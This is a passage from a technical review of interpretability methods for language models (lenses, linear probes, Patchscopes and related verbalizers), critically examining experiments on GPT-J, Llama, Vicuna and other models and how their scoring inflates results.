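Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran their main experiments on the company's closed models but published their code. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the Jacobian lens to Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. This reproduces the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on one prompt, but layer 21 is already 62% of the way through the model.

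Gong and colleagues used the lens on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they located a middle band of layers from the geometry of the lens's directions and the persistence of its readings, then read only within that band. Their results support the claim that middle layers are readable in other models, but they didn't test the early layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) doesn't test them either, because it takes the 38–92% range from Gurnee and colleagues and reads layers 24 to 58 of 63.

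A standard lens has one direction per token, so it can't give a name or phrase of several tokens, such as "black hole", a score of its own. When Llama-3.1-8B had to infer a black hole from a description, "black" ranked eighth at layer 24 of 32, but it could equally have been the start of "black coffee". Gong and colleagues address this by having the model complete such fragments into phrases, then comparing each phrase's representation with the original hidden state.

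Across the five models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten for an average of 36.6% of 2,400 prompts. With the R-lens, another token-level lens, the average was 54.5%. When the right phrase was added to the list of candidates by hand, it ranked in the top ten at least 80% of the time. Finding the phrase was therefore a bigger difficulty than recognising it in the hidden state.

### What a lens reads and what a probe reads

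A probe shows what a decoder can predict about the input from a hidden state, whereas the Jacobian lens estimates which words that state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes these words as things Claude could talk about if asked, not necessarily things it is saying. Because the two methods measure different things, they can give different results for the same layer and both be correct.

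For example, Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue text with lines of a fixed width. The model broke the lines at about the right place, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared among the lens's top tokens. When they asked the model how long a line in the same text was, numbers appeared at 20 positions. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer but did not move the line breaks.

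The model therefore used information about length that the lens didn't show, though a linear probe for line length might have found it. By contrast, when the model was writing a rhyming couplet, the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme before the second line had begun. A probe would find this plan only if a researcher had thought to train one for it.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the overlap between probes and the lens on 90 two-step questions. For each unstated intermediate step, they built a probe direction by averaging the hidden states from prompts that imply that step and subtracting the overall average. A combination of 25 lens directions accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe direction's variance.

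Yet swapping just that part between two concepts changed the model's answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting the lens directions in later layers. For questions of this kind, the lens could read only a small part of the probe direction, but that part had most of the effect on the answer.

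## How does patching a hidden state into another prompt read it?

Patching a hidden state into another prompt lets the model's own layers decode it, whereas a probe or a lens applies little more than a matrix. In early layers, this works well for seeing how a model assembles a name. For next-token prediction, it beats the lenses only from about layer 10 onward.

### A Patchscope step by step

The general form of a Patchscope comes from Ghandeharioun and colleagues. Suppose we want to know whether GPT-J's hidden state at the end of "United States", after layer 5 of 28, is enough to find the country's largest city. The procedure is:

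1. Run the source model M on the source prompt S, here a sentence that mentions the United States. Store the hidden state h at position i ("States") after layer ℓ (layer 5).
2. If necessary, convert h with a map f. When the source and target models are the same, f usually leaves h unchanged.
3. Run the target model M* on the target prompt T, such as "The largest city in x", up to layer ℓ*.
4. At the position i* of the placeholder "x", replace the hidden state with f(h), then run the remaining layers.
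5. Let the model continue the text with f(h) still in place.

In symbols, the replacement is

h̄(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

where the bar marks a hidden state in the target run. If the continuation includes "New York City", the reading has succeeded. The source prompt, position, model and layer determine which state the researcher reads. Five choices on the target side determine how: the prompt T, the position i*, the map f, the model M* and the layer ℓ*.

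Several older methods are special cases of this patching. The logit lens, for example, patches h into the last layer, where only the output step remains, so the target prompt has no effect. The table lists the choices for five methods that use the same model as source and target.

| Method | Target prompt | Position | Map | Target layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Makes no difference | Any | None | Last |
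| Tuned lens | Makes no difference | Any | Learned matrix and offset | Last |
| Restoring states after adding noise (Meng and colleagues) | Source prompt with noise on the subject | Same as source | None | Same as source |
| Token-identity Patchscope | Tokens that repeat themselves | Last | None | Same as source |
| Entity-description Patchscope | Names with short descriptions | Last | None | Same as source |

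### The target model does the decoding

Everything after layer ℓ* acts as the decoder, and it is nonlinear because it contains attention and MLPs. In the exclusive-or example, where the property is the product of two coordinates, the hidden state doesn't help a linear probe, but an MLP in the target run could compute the product. Whether it does depends on what the model learned in pretraining and on whether the target prompt calls for that computation.

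A Patchscope with no learned map needs no labelled examples, so it can't memorise training labels the way a probe with a hidden layer can. It can also give answers that a probe's training set would not include. But those answers can include information that comes from the target model rather than the hidden state. For example, the target model can supply "yen" even if the hidden state only identifies Japan.

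Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the hidden state already contained it. But the method guarantees that only the hidden state passes from the source prompt to the target run. When a state taken from "Wales" leads the model to describe Princess Diana, any information from the source prompt that led to her came through that one vector.

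A failed reading is harder to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that the patched state can put the target run in conditions that did not occur in training. The model may then lose or distort part of what the state contains.

### Reading the next-token prediction

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how early in a model's layers its next-token prediction can be read from a hidden state. They used LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B (a LLaMA model fine-tuned on user-shared conversations), GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B, which have 28 to 40 layers. The source prompts were 2,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of training text, cut off at random points.

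Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a target prompt that repeats each of several random tokens, such as "cat→cat; 135→135; hello→hello; ?". They replaced the hidden state at its final token with the one from the source text, at the same layer. They counted a reading as correct if its top token matched the model's own top prediction for the source text. For comparison, they used the logit lens and a version of the tuned lens. They fitted the latter on 10,000 other samples, using least squares to map each layer's hidden states to those of the last layer.

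From layer 10 onward, the Patchscope beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens on all four models, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Every method did worse in the first 10 layers, where the Patchscope was no better than the logit lens and the tuned lens was slightly better than both, perhaps because it was trained.

The paper concludes that early hidden states mostly carry the prediction regardless of their context, but its results support this only from about layer 10. That is a quarter of the way through LLaMA2 13B and more than a third of the way through GPT-J. Patching makes the next-token prediction hardly any easier to read from the first 10 layers.

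The state enters the target run at the layer it came from, so it passes through the same remaining layers as in the source run, and only the text around it differs. A wrong prediction therefore means either that the later layers of the source run still needed information from other positions, or that the target prompt interfered. Ghandeharioun and colleagues favour the first explanation, since models combine information from the input in these layers.

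Interference from the target prompt probably contributes too. In the prompt's pattern, an arrow follows the patched token. If an early hidden state still mostly represents an ordinary token, the model may output the arrow, which counts as an error.

The exact tokens in the prompt seem to matter little. Five random sets of examples gave similar results on LLaMA2 13B, especially in the upper layers. But replacing the examples with padding, so that only one real token remained, generally made the readings worse.

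### Watching a name come together

The entity-description Patchscope is better suited to early layers because it prompts the model to describe what the hidden state represents rather than predict which word comes next. Its target prompt gives three names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ends with the placeholder "x". The researchers patched in the state from the last token of a name, and the model then generated a description.

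The table summarises what the models wrote for three names. A dash marks a layer for which Ghandeharioun and colleagues list no reading.

| Source layer | "Diana, Princess of Wales" (Vicuna 13B) | "Alexander the Great" (Pythia 12B) | "Paris Hilton" (Vicuna 13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A country in the United Kingdom | Great Britain | A type of pasta |
| 2 | A country in the United Kingdom | The Wall Street crash of 1929 | Hilton Hotels |
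| 3 | A country in Europe | A Wall Street bubble | Hilton Hotels |
| 4 | A title of queens | Wall Street | Hilton Hotels |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | An ancient Greek ruler | A socialite |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates and marriage | – | A socialite |
| 7 | – | – | A placeholder for a variable |

The readings suggest that the last token's hidden state gradually includes information from more of the name. They also show confusions that a researcher training a probe would be unlikely to include as classes. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe the same progression in a web article, *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (2024), and note that the name's tokens seem to be added from last to first. They say more work is needed to confirm the pattern at scale.

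A reading may name an entity that the source model had not represented. For "Great" at layer 1, Pythia continued the text with "Britain" and then described Great Britain. The state may have contained only the word "Great", with the target run supplying its most likely continuation. Similarly, "Smith" became the Smithsonian in Vicuna and Smith & Wesson in Pythia.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also interpret the readings generously at times. At layer 3 of Pythia, the reading for "Nineteen Eighty-Four" was a Chinese football club called "Four Lions". They count this as evidence that part of "Eighty" had reached the hidden state, because a real club, the Mighty Lions, has the letters "ighty" in its name.

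The reading for Diana is more convincing, but it has another possible explanation. By layer 5, the state pointed to the wife of the Prince of Wales. If layer 6 only made this clearer, the target model could have named Diana because she is the best-known woman with that title, without any information from the word "Diana". Running the same test on "Catherine, Princess of Wales" would distinguish the two possibilities.

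In a larger test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities from PopQA, a dataset of factual questions. They read the first 10 layers and compared the models' descriptions of the entities with Wikipedia's. They used ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. In both Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B, the scores rose over the first 5 layers and then slowly fell. A measure based on meaning gave similar results.

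The rise fits the earlier experiments on ordinary words, in which Llama-2-7B took up to six layers to combine a word's tokens. Rare entities scored much lower than popular ones throughout. The models may combine the tokens of rare names less well, or they may have less information to write about those entities.

The target model can also be a larger model from the same family as the source. Patching states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, after transforming them with a learned matrix and offset, generally gave better descriptions than patching them back into Vicuna 7B. This didn't help with Pythia, where the 6.9-billion-parameter model wrote better descriptions than the 12-billion-parameter one.

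### Placeholder contamination

The hidden states probably keep their information about the entity after layer 5, even though the scores fall. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna 13B described the socialite at layers 5 and 6, but from layer 7 onward it described the letter "x", and at layer 10 it wrote that x is a placeholder. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination.

It happens because the patch replaces the placeholder only from layer ℓ* upward, so the layers below still hold the representation of "x" at that position. The first token of the description is unaffected, since the model computes it from the patched state at the last position. Each later token goes through all the layers, and in those below ℓ* it can attend to the representation of "x". A higher target layer leaves the placeholder in more layers.

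Sometimes the two get mixed up. For "James Bond", the reading from layer 10 described a variable for a film's number in the series.

This Patchscope uses the same layer for source and target, so reading a later source layer brings more contamination. A curve that falls with depth is therefore poor evidence about the source model. One solution is to always patch into a layer near the bottom of the stack. Hussein and colleagues patched states from all layers of a 40-layer model into its first layer. They had another language model rate the resulting descriptions against Wikipedia's, and found that the 40-layer model usually resolved names before layer 20. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) patches even lower, by replacing the placeholder's embedding, which leaves no trace of the placeholder at that position.

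With an early target layer, however, the state goes through the early layers a second time, and their MLPs may add facts about the subject that the state did not yet contain at the source layer. The reading may then make those facts seem to be present earlier than they are. Using the same layer for source and target avoids this repetition but allows contamination.

Hussein and colleagues recommend starting by patching the hidden state into the same layer it came from, using an earlier target layer for longer descriptions, and putting the placeholder near the end of the prompt. They have no general rules for choosing a set-up, and suggest that complicated prompts may require testing many set-ups.

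### Learning the target prompt

A badly chosen prompt may fail to bring out information that the hidden state contains. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by training the prompt. The paper tested whether a single hidden state in GPT-J reveals tokens beyond the next one. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model is about to write "New York City", and the hidden state at "in" might already reveal "York" and "City".

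Future Lens moved the hidden state at the last token of one prompt to the end of another prompt, at the same layer. Some of the receiving prompts were ordinary phrases, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". Others consisted of ten vectors, with a separate set for each layer. These vectors were trained on 10,000 samples to make the continuation match that of the original prompt, while GPT-J stayed frozen.

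To predict a later token, the method adds the correct earlier ones to the target prompt. The run that should produce "York" already contains "New", so "York" is fairly easy to guess. Pal and colleagues therefore compared their results with a bigram model, which predicts each token from the previous one alone and was right 20.1% of the time. The trained prompts were right over 48% of the time and outperformed every other method they tried, including linear models. Accuracy again peaked in the middle of the model, at layer 14 of 28.

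The test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made later tokens easier to predict too. Accuracy rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%.

Training the prompt removes one of patching's advantages. Each layer's prompt has ten vectors of 4,096 entries, or about 41,000 adjustable numbers, and it can learn regularities of language as well as how to read the state. The bigram comparison accounts for the simplest of these regularities.

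### Summaries of a hidden state

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a method similar to Patchscopes, called *SelfIE*, at about the same time. They gave the 80-layer LLaMA-2-70B-Chat a message of five identical placeholders, followed by the start of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At layer 3, they replaced all five placeholders with the same hidden state, and the model wrote a summary.

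Once the model has written "Mount Everest", it may add that the mountain is a popular tourist attraction whether or not the state contained anything about tourism. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues give each word a relevancy score:

relevancy = p(word | prompt, words so far, hidden state) − p(word | prompt, words so far)

A word scores close to zero if the model would have written it anyway, given the words before it, so a low score doesn't show that the state lacked the information. If the state contained both the mountain and its popularity with tourists, "tourist" could still score low, because "Mount Everest" alone makes that word likely.

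Chen and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of events in simulated text-game worlds. For 3,400 descriptions, they patched in the state from the last mention of an object and asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about the object's condition. The model chose correctly 60–80% of the time, depending on the source layer, and later layers gave better results. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well.

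They take this as evidence that the summaries are faithful to the hidden states. It shows that the readings contain some correct information, but guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so the weakest layers were not far above chance. The improvement with depth resembles the curves for linear probes.

### Amplifying the state

In *Superscopes*, Jacobi and Niv (2025) suggest that some readings fail because the relevant features are too weak. They multiply a vector by a number α before patching it. The vector can be a whole hidden state or only the output that one MLP adds to it.

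For "Alexander the Great", the hidden states after layers 4 and 5 led the model to describe Barack Obama. With α = 3, the same states led it to describe an ancient Greek king, a description that the ordinary method produced only at layer 6. For "Saturday Night Live", the state after layer 2 led the model to describe the charity event Live Aid. The MLP output from that layer produced nonsense on its own, but with α = 15 the model described a live television variety show.

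If these examples are typical, an ordinary Patchscope can miss information that has already entered the stream. But amplification multiplies every feature in the vector by the same α, so it can't strengthen a weak feature relative to the others. Most current models also rescale each vector to a standard size before every attention and MLP step, which cancels α at the input to those steps.

Amplification more likely helps by reducing how much the later layers change the vector. The layers of the target run add their own outputs to it, and these change a larger vector proportionally less. This would help most with an isolated MLP output, which may be small enough for those additions to overwhelm it.

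The evidence also comes partly from selecting the best of several values of α. Jacobi and Niv tried values from 1 to 15, and their software picks the best by similarity score. In their larger comparison, they counted a reading as successful if its similarity was at least 0.3, a threshold they chose based on what they had observed. Amplified readings succeeded more often over layers 1 to 7, but trying several values gives more chances of a match than ordinary patching, which has only α = 1.

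### Newer models and the choice of settings

Other patching experiments also count the best of many attempts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a Patchscope to correct a model's answers to two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created a certain programming language. They moved the hidden state from the end of the question back to the place where the company's name would go. On 46 questions whose steps Vicuna 13B could answer separately, it answered 50% correctly with the patch, compared with 20% without it and 36% when told to think step by step instead.

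A question counted as solved if any combination of source and target layer worked. With 40 layers, that allowed up to 1,600 attempts per question, while each of the other methods allowed only one. The authors call the result a proof of concept and note that they also used their knowledge of how the questions were built.

The same issue affects results on newer models. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used Patchscopes to try to extract six kinds of facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, from layers 1 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. The average accuracy was 38% for Llama and 27% for Ministral. For the same six kinds of facts in GPT-J, the accuracies that Ghandeharioun and colleagues report average about 52%.

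Both groups counted an answer as correct if it appeared at any target layer. When Li and colleagues patched Llama's layer 15 into the first layer only, average accuracy fell to about 12%. The drop could come partly from using a single source layer, but it suggests that much of the method's accuracy depends on trying every target layer. Someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which of the 32 continuations to believe.

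Names were also hard to read in newer models. In the experiments by Hochman and colleagues described earlier, patching seldom made Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B write a person's full name. The patched states came from the layers that the model needed to retrieve a fact about the person, so the experiments don't directly repeat the Diana one, but their results make smooth sequences like Diana's look less typical.

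*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports better agreement. It uses almost the same entity-description prompt to study multi-step questions, partly because the method can show knowledge in earlier layers. It repeats the patching three times per question and finds trends on two-step questions consistent with earlier work, despite using a different dataset.

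## Does patching read early layers better than a linear probe?

In the main direct comparison, patching recovered facts from early layers more often than a linear probe did. But the comparison favored patching, which had many attempts at each answer, while the probe had one guess and often very few training examples. The model that decodes a patched hidden state can also supply a fact that the state doesn't contain, so a correct answer may show only that the state identifies the subject.

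### Twelve relations in GPT-J

The currency probe discussed earlier comes from this test. Ghandeharioun and colleagues began with 33 relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. Of these, 25 were factual, such as a company's chief executive, and 8 were commonsense, such as the colour of a fruit. After they removed the facts that GPT-J could not state, 12 relations still had at least 15 examples each, for a total of 1,453 examples.

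Both methods read the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name in a Wikipedia passage. The probe was a separate logistic regression for each layer and relation, tested with three-fold cross-validation. For patching, the target prompt stated the relation in words, as in "The official currency of x", and the researchers tried every target layer.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all source layers. The number after ± is the standard deviation across layers, so it shows how much accuracy changed with depth, not how uncertain the average is.

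| Relation | Linear probe | Patching | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a fruit's inside | 37.4 ± 6.6 | 38.0 ± 18.7 | Neither |
| Colour of a fruit's outside | 35.5 ± 3.1 | 71.0 ± 13.3 | Patching |
| Category of an object | 65.6 ± 10.5 | 54.8 ± 11.3 | Probe |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8 ± 3.7 | 91.9 ± 1.7 | Patching |
| Task done with a tool | 10.1 ± 3.2 | 48.1 ± 13.2 | Patching |
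| Chief executive of a company | 5.0 ± 2.6 | 47.8 ± 13.9 | Patching |
| Currency of a country | 17.7 ± 2.2 | 51.0 ± 8.9 | Patching |
| Country a dish comes from | 5.1 ± 3.7 | 63.8 ± 11.3 | Patching |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 ± 9.1 | 72.2 ± 7.2 | Neither |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 ± 10.3 | 46.3 ± 14.2 | Neither |
| Company behind a product | 58.9 ± 7.2 | 63.2 ± 10.7 | Neither |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5 ± 5.3 | 18.4 ± 5.1 | Neither |

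Patching averaged 55.5% over all twelve relations, and the probe averaged 38.0%. On the five relations where the two methods did not differ significantly, patching averaged 47.6% and the probe 48.7%.

Patching consistently beat the linear probe in the early layers and matched or beat it in the middle ones. Almost all the cases where the probe did better were in later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that hidden states in those layers shift toward predicting the next token, which makes other information about the subject harder for the model to access.

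### Many attempts against one guess

Patching produced 28 continuations for each hidden state, one per target layer of GPT-J. Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted patching as correct if any of the 28 contained the answer within 20 tokens. They counted the probe as correct only if it assigned the answer the highest probability.

Suppose each continuation has a 2% chance of containing the right answer by accident. If the 28 continuations are independent, the chance that at least one contains it is

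1 − 0.98²⁸ ≈ 0.43

or 43%. Neighbouring target layers probably produce similar text, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be large enough to affect the comparison.

Accidental hits are most likely for relations with few possible answers. Substances are nearly always solid, liquid or gas, so it seems plausible that a continuation would name the right phase by chance 10% of the time. At least one of 28 independent continuations would then be right 95% of the time. Accidental hits should also be about equally common at every source layer, because they don't depend on what the hidden state contains. Patching's accuracy on phases was 91.9% and varied by only 1.7 points across source layers, the smallest variation for patching in the table. Much of patching's advantage over the probe on this relation may therefore come from the scoring.

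Chance cannot explain the 47.8% for chief executives, because a model is very unlikely to name the right person by accident. Here, the patched state must have given GPT-J a good deal of information about which company the passage mentioned. A researcher could measure accidental hits for any relation by patching in the hidden state of a different subject and counting how often the original answer still appears.

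Patching results can also be unstable. When Li and colleagues reran their Patchscopes experiments on Llama 3.1 8B one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors, average accuracy rose from 38% to 49%, which they attribute to non-determinism. The change is at least as large as the gap between the two methods on six of the twelve GPT-J relations.

### Answers the probe had never seen

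A probe can only predict labels from its training data, and this restriction probably lowered its accuracy a lot here. In a blog post on the work, Ghandeharioun and colleagues report that the currency data has 83 prompts and 14 currencies. With at most five passages per country, the prompts must cover at least 17 countries. If there were exactly 17, at least 11 of them shared their currency with no other country in the data.

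If the test countries were absent from training, the probe would get those 11 wrong at every layer. Its accuracy could then not exceed about 35%, however clearly the hidden states encoded currency. Such a limit would explain why the actual accuracy was 17.7% and changed little across layers. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether early layers are harder to read than late ones.

The paper does not specify whether all passages about one subject went into the same fold, but the scores suggest they mostly did. With five passages per country and a random split, about 99% of test passages would have had another passage about the same country in the training set, so the probe could have memorised each country's label. Yet on seven other relations, including capitals and largest cities, the probe scored exactly 0% at every layer, while patching averaged between 14% and 68%. Ghandeharioun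 and colleagues left these relations out of the main comparison and attribute the zeros to having fewer than 15 examples.

The 5.0% for chief executives fits less well, since few companies share a chief executive. Some companies may have passages in both the training and test sets.

The probe also had little data to learn from. Six of the twelve relations had fewer than 40 examples, so each of their probes trained on at most 26 vectors of 4,096 numbers. Patching seems to have won mainly where examples were scarce. Li and colleagues used six of the same relations and generated their data with the same code. They had 36 examples for dishes and 128 for currencies, compared with 176 to 1,344 for each of the other four. On GPT-J, patching was significantly better on dishes and currencies and on none of the other four. (The exact counts for GPT-J were different, because the filter depends on which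 facts a model knows.)

A fairer comparison for patching would be a probe trained to identify the country, followed by an ordinary question to GPT-J about that country's currency. GPT-J could answer every question in this dataset, so these two steps would succeed about as often as the probe identified the country correctly. Unlike patching, the probe would still need a list of countries and passages about each one.

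That helps a researcher who has few labelled examples or doesn't know the possible answers. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues go further and say that linear functions often cannot decode the information in early layers. The failure of a probe trained on 26 examples is poor evidence for this, because such a probe might also miss a property that the layer encodes linearly.

### Layers as samples

The significance tests treated each layer's accuracy as a separate sample, but the scores are far from independent, because every layer was tested on the same examples and neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. The p-values for patching's six wins are all below 0.00001. They show that patching was reliably ahead across the layers of GPT-J on these examples, but not that it would be ahead on other countries or companies. If the currency data covered 17 countries, an accuracy near 50% would have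 a standard error of about 12 points from the choice of countries alone.

The description of the tests also contains a mistake. Ghandeharioun and colleagues write that they calculated accuracy for each layer of a 40-layer model, but GPT-J has 28 layers. For athletes' positions, they report a t-value of −2.066 and a p-value of 0.049, which fit 27 or 28 layers. With 40 layers, the p-value would be about 0.046. So they probably ran the tests on GPT-J, and the 40 may come from the 13-billion-parameter models in their other experiments.

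There are smaller inconsistencies too. The probe's accuracy on object categories is 65.6% in one list and 68.9% in another. The t-value for constellations is negative, which would mean the probe did better, but patching's average is slightly higher. None of these inconsistencies changes which method scored higher on any relation.

### Why patching would lead in early layers

A linear probe for currencies needs a direction that countries with the same currency share. Patching can work without one, as long as GPT-J can identify the country from the hidden state, because the layers after the patch can retrieve the currency. Since early MLPs add facts about a subject to its hidden state, many early states probably identify the country before they contain a shared direction for its currency.

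The researchers tested only facts that GPT-J stated correctly when the prompt named the subject, so replacing the hidden state with the subject's name would give a score of 100%. A patched state that only identified the subject could come close to that.

The results for different target layers fit this explanation. Patching worked best when the source and target layers were both early to middle, which leaves GPT-J many layers to retrieve the fact. Accuracy was lower for late target layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this to placeholder contamination, but having fewer layers left to retrieve the fact could also contribute.

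Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only that the model can extract the attribute from the hidden state alone, not that the state encodes it explicitly. The GPT-J results support this claim, at least for relations where accidental hits are unlikely. The claim implies that by an early layer, the last token of a name often holds enough information to pick out the right company or country.

In their blog post, they ask the broader question of how early in its computation the model has the attribute. The experiment can't answer this, because patching might produce "yen" from little more than the embedding of "Japan". That would show that GPT-J has learned what Japan's currency is, but not when it retrieves this fact.

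### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues asked whether patching and related methods provide privileged information, which is information about a model that can be learned from its internal states but not from its input or ordinary prompting. A country's currency doesn't qualify if the input names the country, because anyone who knows the currency can answer from the input. An example could be a factual error that one model has learned, if no amount of prompting brought it out.

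They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six relations from the GPT-J comparison. For the control, they gave the model the source text followed by the question, with no patched hidden states. If patching had access to useful information beyond the text, it should have done better than the control. The control averaged 64% and patching 38%, and patching was significantly worse on five of the six relations. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, the control averaged 68% and patching 27%.

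This gap is more striking because the scoring rules allowed patching 32 attempts on Llama and the control only one. The 20-token limit also put the control at a disadvantage, because chat models often begin with a preamble.

However, the control had the whole text, while patching had only one vector from it, and that vector may not have been the best choice. Li and colleagues describe patching the state of the last token, and one of their prompts is "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin,". If they used the prompt's last token, the state came from the comma, several tokens after the country's name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the last token of the name itself.

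They also tested LIT (latent interpretation tuning), in which a language model learns from examples to answer questions about another model's hidden states. LIT receives the states of all tokens at one layer. It averaged 64% on Llama, the same as the text alone. It did significantly better than the text on athletes' positions and sports, and significantly worse on the countries that dishes come from. Some of its advantage on athletes may come from being trained to answer briefly.

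These results show that the six relations are a poor test, because a method can do well on them without learning anything about the model beyond what the text provides. Patching may still have used the hidden states.

### Reconstructing the text

A verbalizer never sees the source text, so Li and colleagues also checked whether the hidden states contain enough of it to answer the questions. They trained text inversion models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a passage from its hidden states at layer 15 of Llama's 32. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to a copy of Llama that received no hidden states.

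Reconstruction from the states of all tokens was nearly perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. This is expected because each state in the residual stream starts out as the embedding of its own token. With a single state, the better of two inversion models scored only 13, but it often preserved the type of sentence. For example, it turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

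The table compares the methods' results on Llama, in percent. The patching and LIT results are averages over source layers 1 to 15. The reconstructed text comes from a single state at layer 15.

| Relation | Patching | Reconstructed text | LIT | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 31 | 44 | 79 | 82 |
| Country a dish comes from | 21 | 25 | 45 | 58 |
| Athlete's position | 41 | 21 | 66 | 59 |
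| Athlete's sport | 73 | 49 | 84 | 76 |
| Company behind a product | 32 | 39 | 67 | 67 |
| Constellation of a star | 28 | 5 | 41 | 43 |

The reconstructed text did at least as well as patching on currencies, dishes and products, but clearly worse on the other three relations. Patching again had 32 attempts per state. When Li and colleagues patched layer 15 into the first layer only, the reconstruction did better on every relation except constellations, where both scored about 5%.

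The control's scores are even closer to LIT's. Text reconstructed from all the layer 15 states gave 82% on currencies and 68% on products, compared with 79% and 67% for LIT.

Li and colleagues conclude that verbalizers could be answering from an implicit reconstruction of the input. This is possible, but a reconstruction from one state is not a purely textual control. By layer 15, the model may have added facts about the subject to that state, and the inversion model could use them to guess the missing words. For example, a stadium's name is easier to guess from a state that already contains information about football. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained the inversion models to reproduce the exact text.

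They also trained inversion models at layer 7, in the first third of Llama. Answers based on a single state from this layer were right 21% of the time on average, compared with 26% or 31% at layer 15, depending on the inversion model. A fairly early state therefore contains some of the text needed to answer, even if the model has not yet retrieved the fact.

### People who don't exist

A stricter test needs facts that the model under study knows and the verbalizer doesn't. Li and colleagues created a dataset of such facts, PersonaQA, about 72 fictional people. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They had other language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these texts. The verbalizer was a Llama model without this training.

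The dataset has three versions. In the original version, the attributes suit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the same attributes are assigned to different people, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, both the names and the attributes are invented, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The researchers obtained the hidden states by giving the trained model prompts such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz". They then patched a state into a prompt such as "The country of origin for x". The table shows the percent accuracy, averaged over the six attributes, for these tests and for two later tests in which the verbalizer also learned invented facts.

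| Model under study had learned | Verbalizer had learned | Text only | Patching | LIT | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts | None of them | 15 | 23 | 33 | – |
| Shuffled facts | None of them | 1 | 12 | 4 | – |
| Fantasy facts | None of them | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Fantasy facts about 200 people | Facts about 160 of them | – | 35 | 24 | 25 |
| None of them | Fantasy facts | – | 37 | 27 | – |

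On the fantasy facts, patching and LIT scored 0% on every attribute, although the model under study could state 50–92% of them when prompted. These scores may reflect gaps in the verbalizers' vocabulary as much as a failure to read the hidden state, because a verbalizer that has never encountered "Veloria" is unlikely to write it even if the state represents it clearly.

The shuffled facts avoid this problem, because every verbalizer can produce the words "France" and "skiing". LIT named the shuffled country for 3% of the people and the original one for 94%. It evidently extracted the names from the hidden states and inferred a plausible country from them, without using what the model had learned about those people.

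Patching scored 12% on the shuffled facts, mostly because of sports and board games, where it scored 24% and 27%. To see whether repeated attempts could explain this, Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama model each question 32 times, without giving it hidden states, and counted a question as correct if any answer was right. The model scored 19% on both sports and board games, and at most 7% on the other attributes. If the attempts were independent and every question equally hard, a success rate of about 0.7% per attempt would produce a score of 19%. Most of patching's apparent success here could therefore come from guessing.

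In the shuffled test, the researchers confirmed that a trained model could state its fantasy facts when asked, but this doesn't establish that it retrieves a person's country while reading "My name is Mohammad Aziz". If it retrieves the fact only after a question, no method could read the fact from the hidden states of that sentence. A probe trained on the shuffled people might have helped to settle this.

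### Teaching the verbalizer the same facts

Li and colleagues did compare patching with a linear probe, on a larger set of 200 fantasy people. They trained the model under study on all 200 and the verbalizer on 160. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so the verbalizer's training now covered the vocabulary. They trained the probe on layer 15 states for the same 160 people, then tested all methods on the other 40.

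Patching averaged 35%, the probe 25% and LIT 24%, but the order varied between attributes. The probe was best on food, at 38%, while patching led on music by 47% to 20%. With only 40 test people, a score of 25% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the one-point gap between the probe and LIT is too small to show which is better. As before, patching's 32 attempts may explain part of its lead.

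The probe was not a strong baseline either. Li and colleagues trained it for only five iterations, which may have left it well short of the best linear fit.

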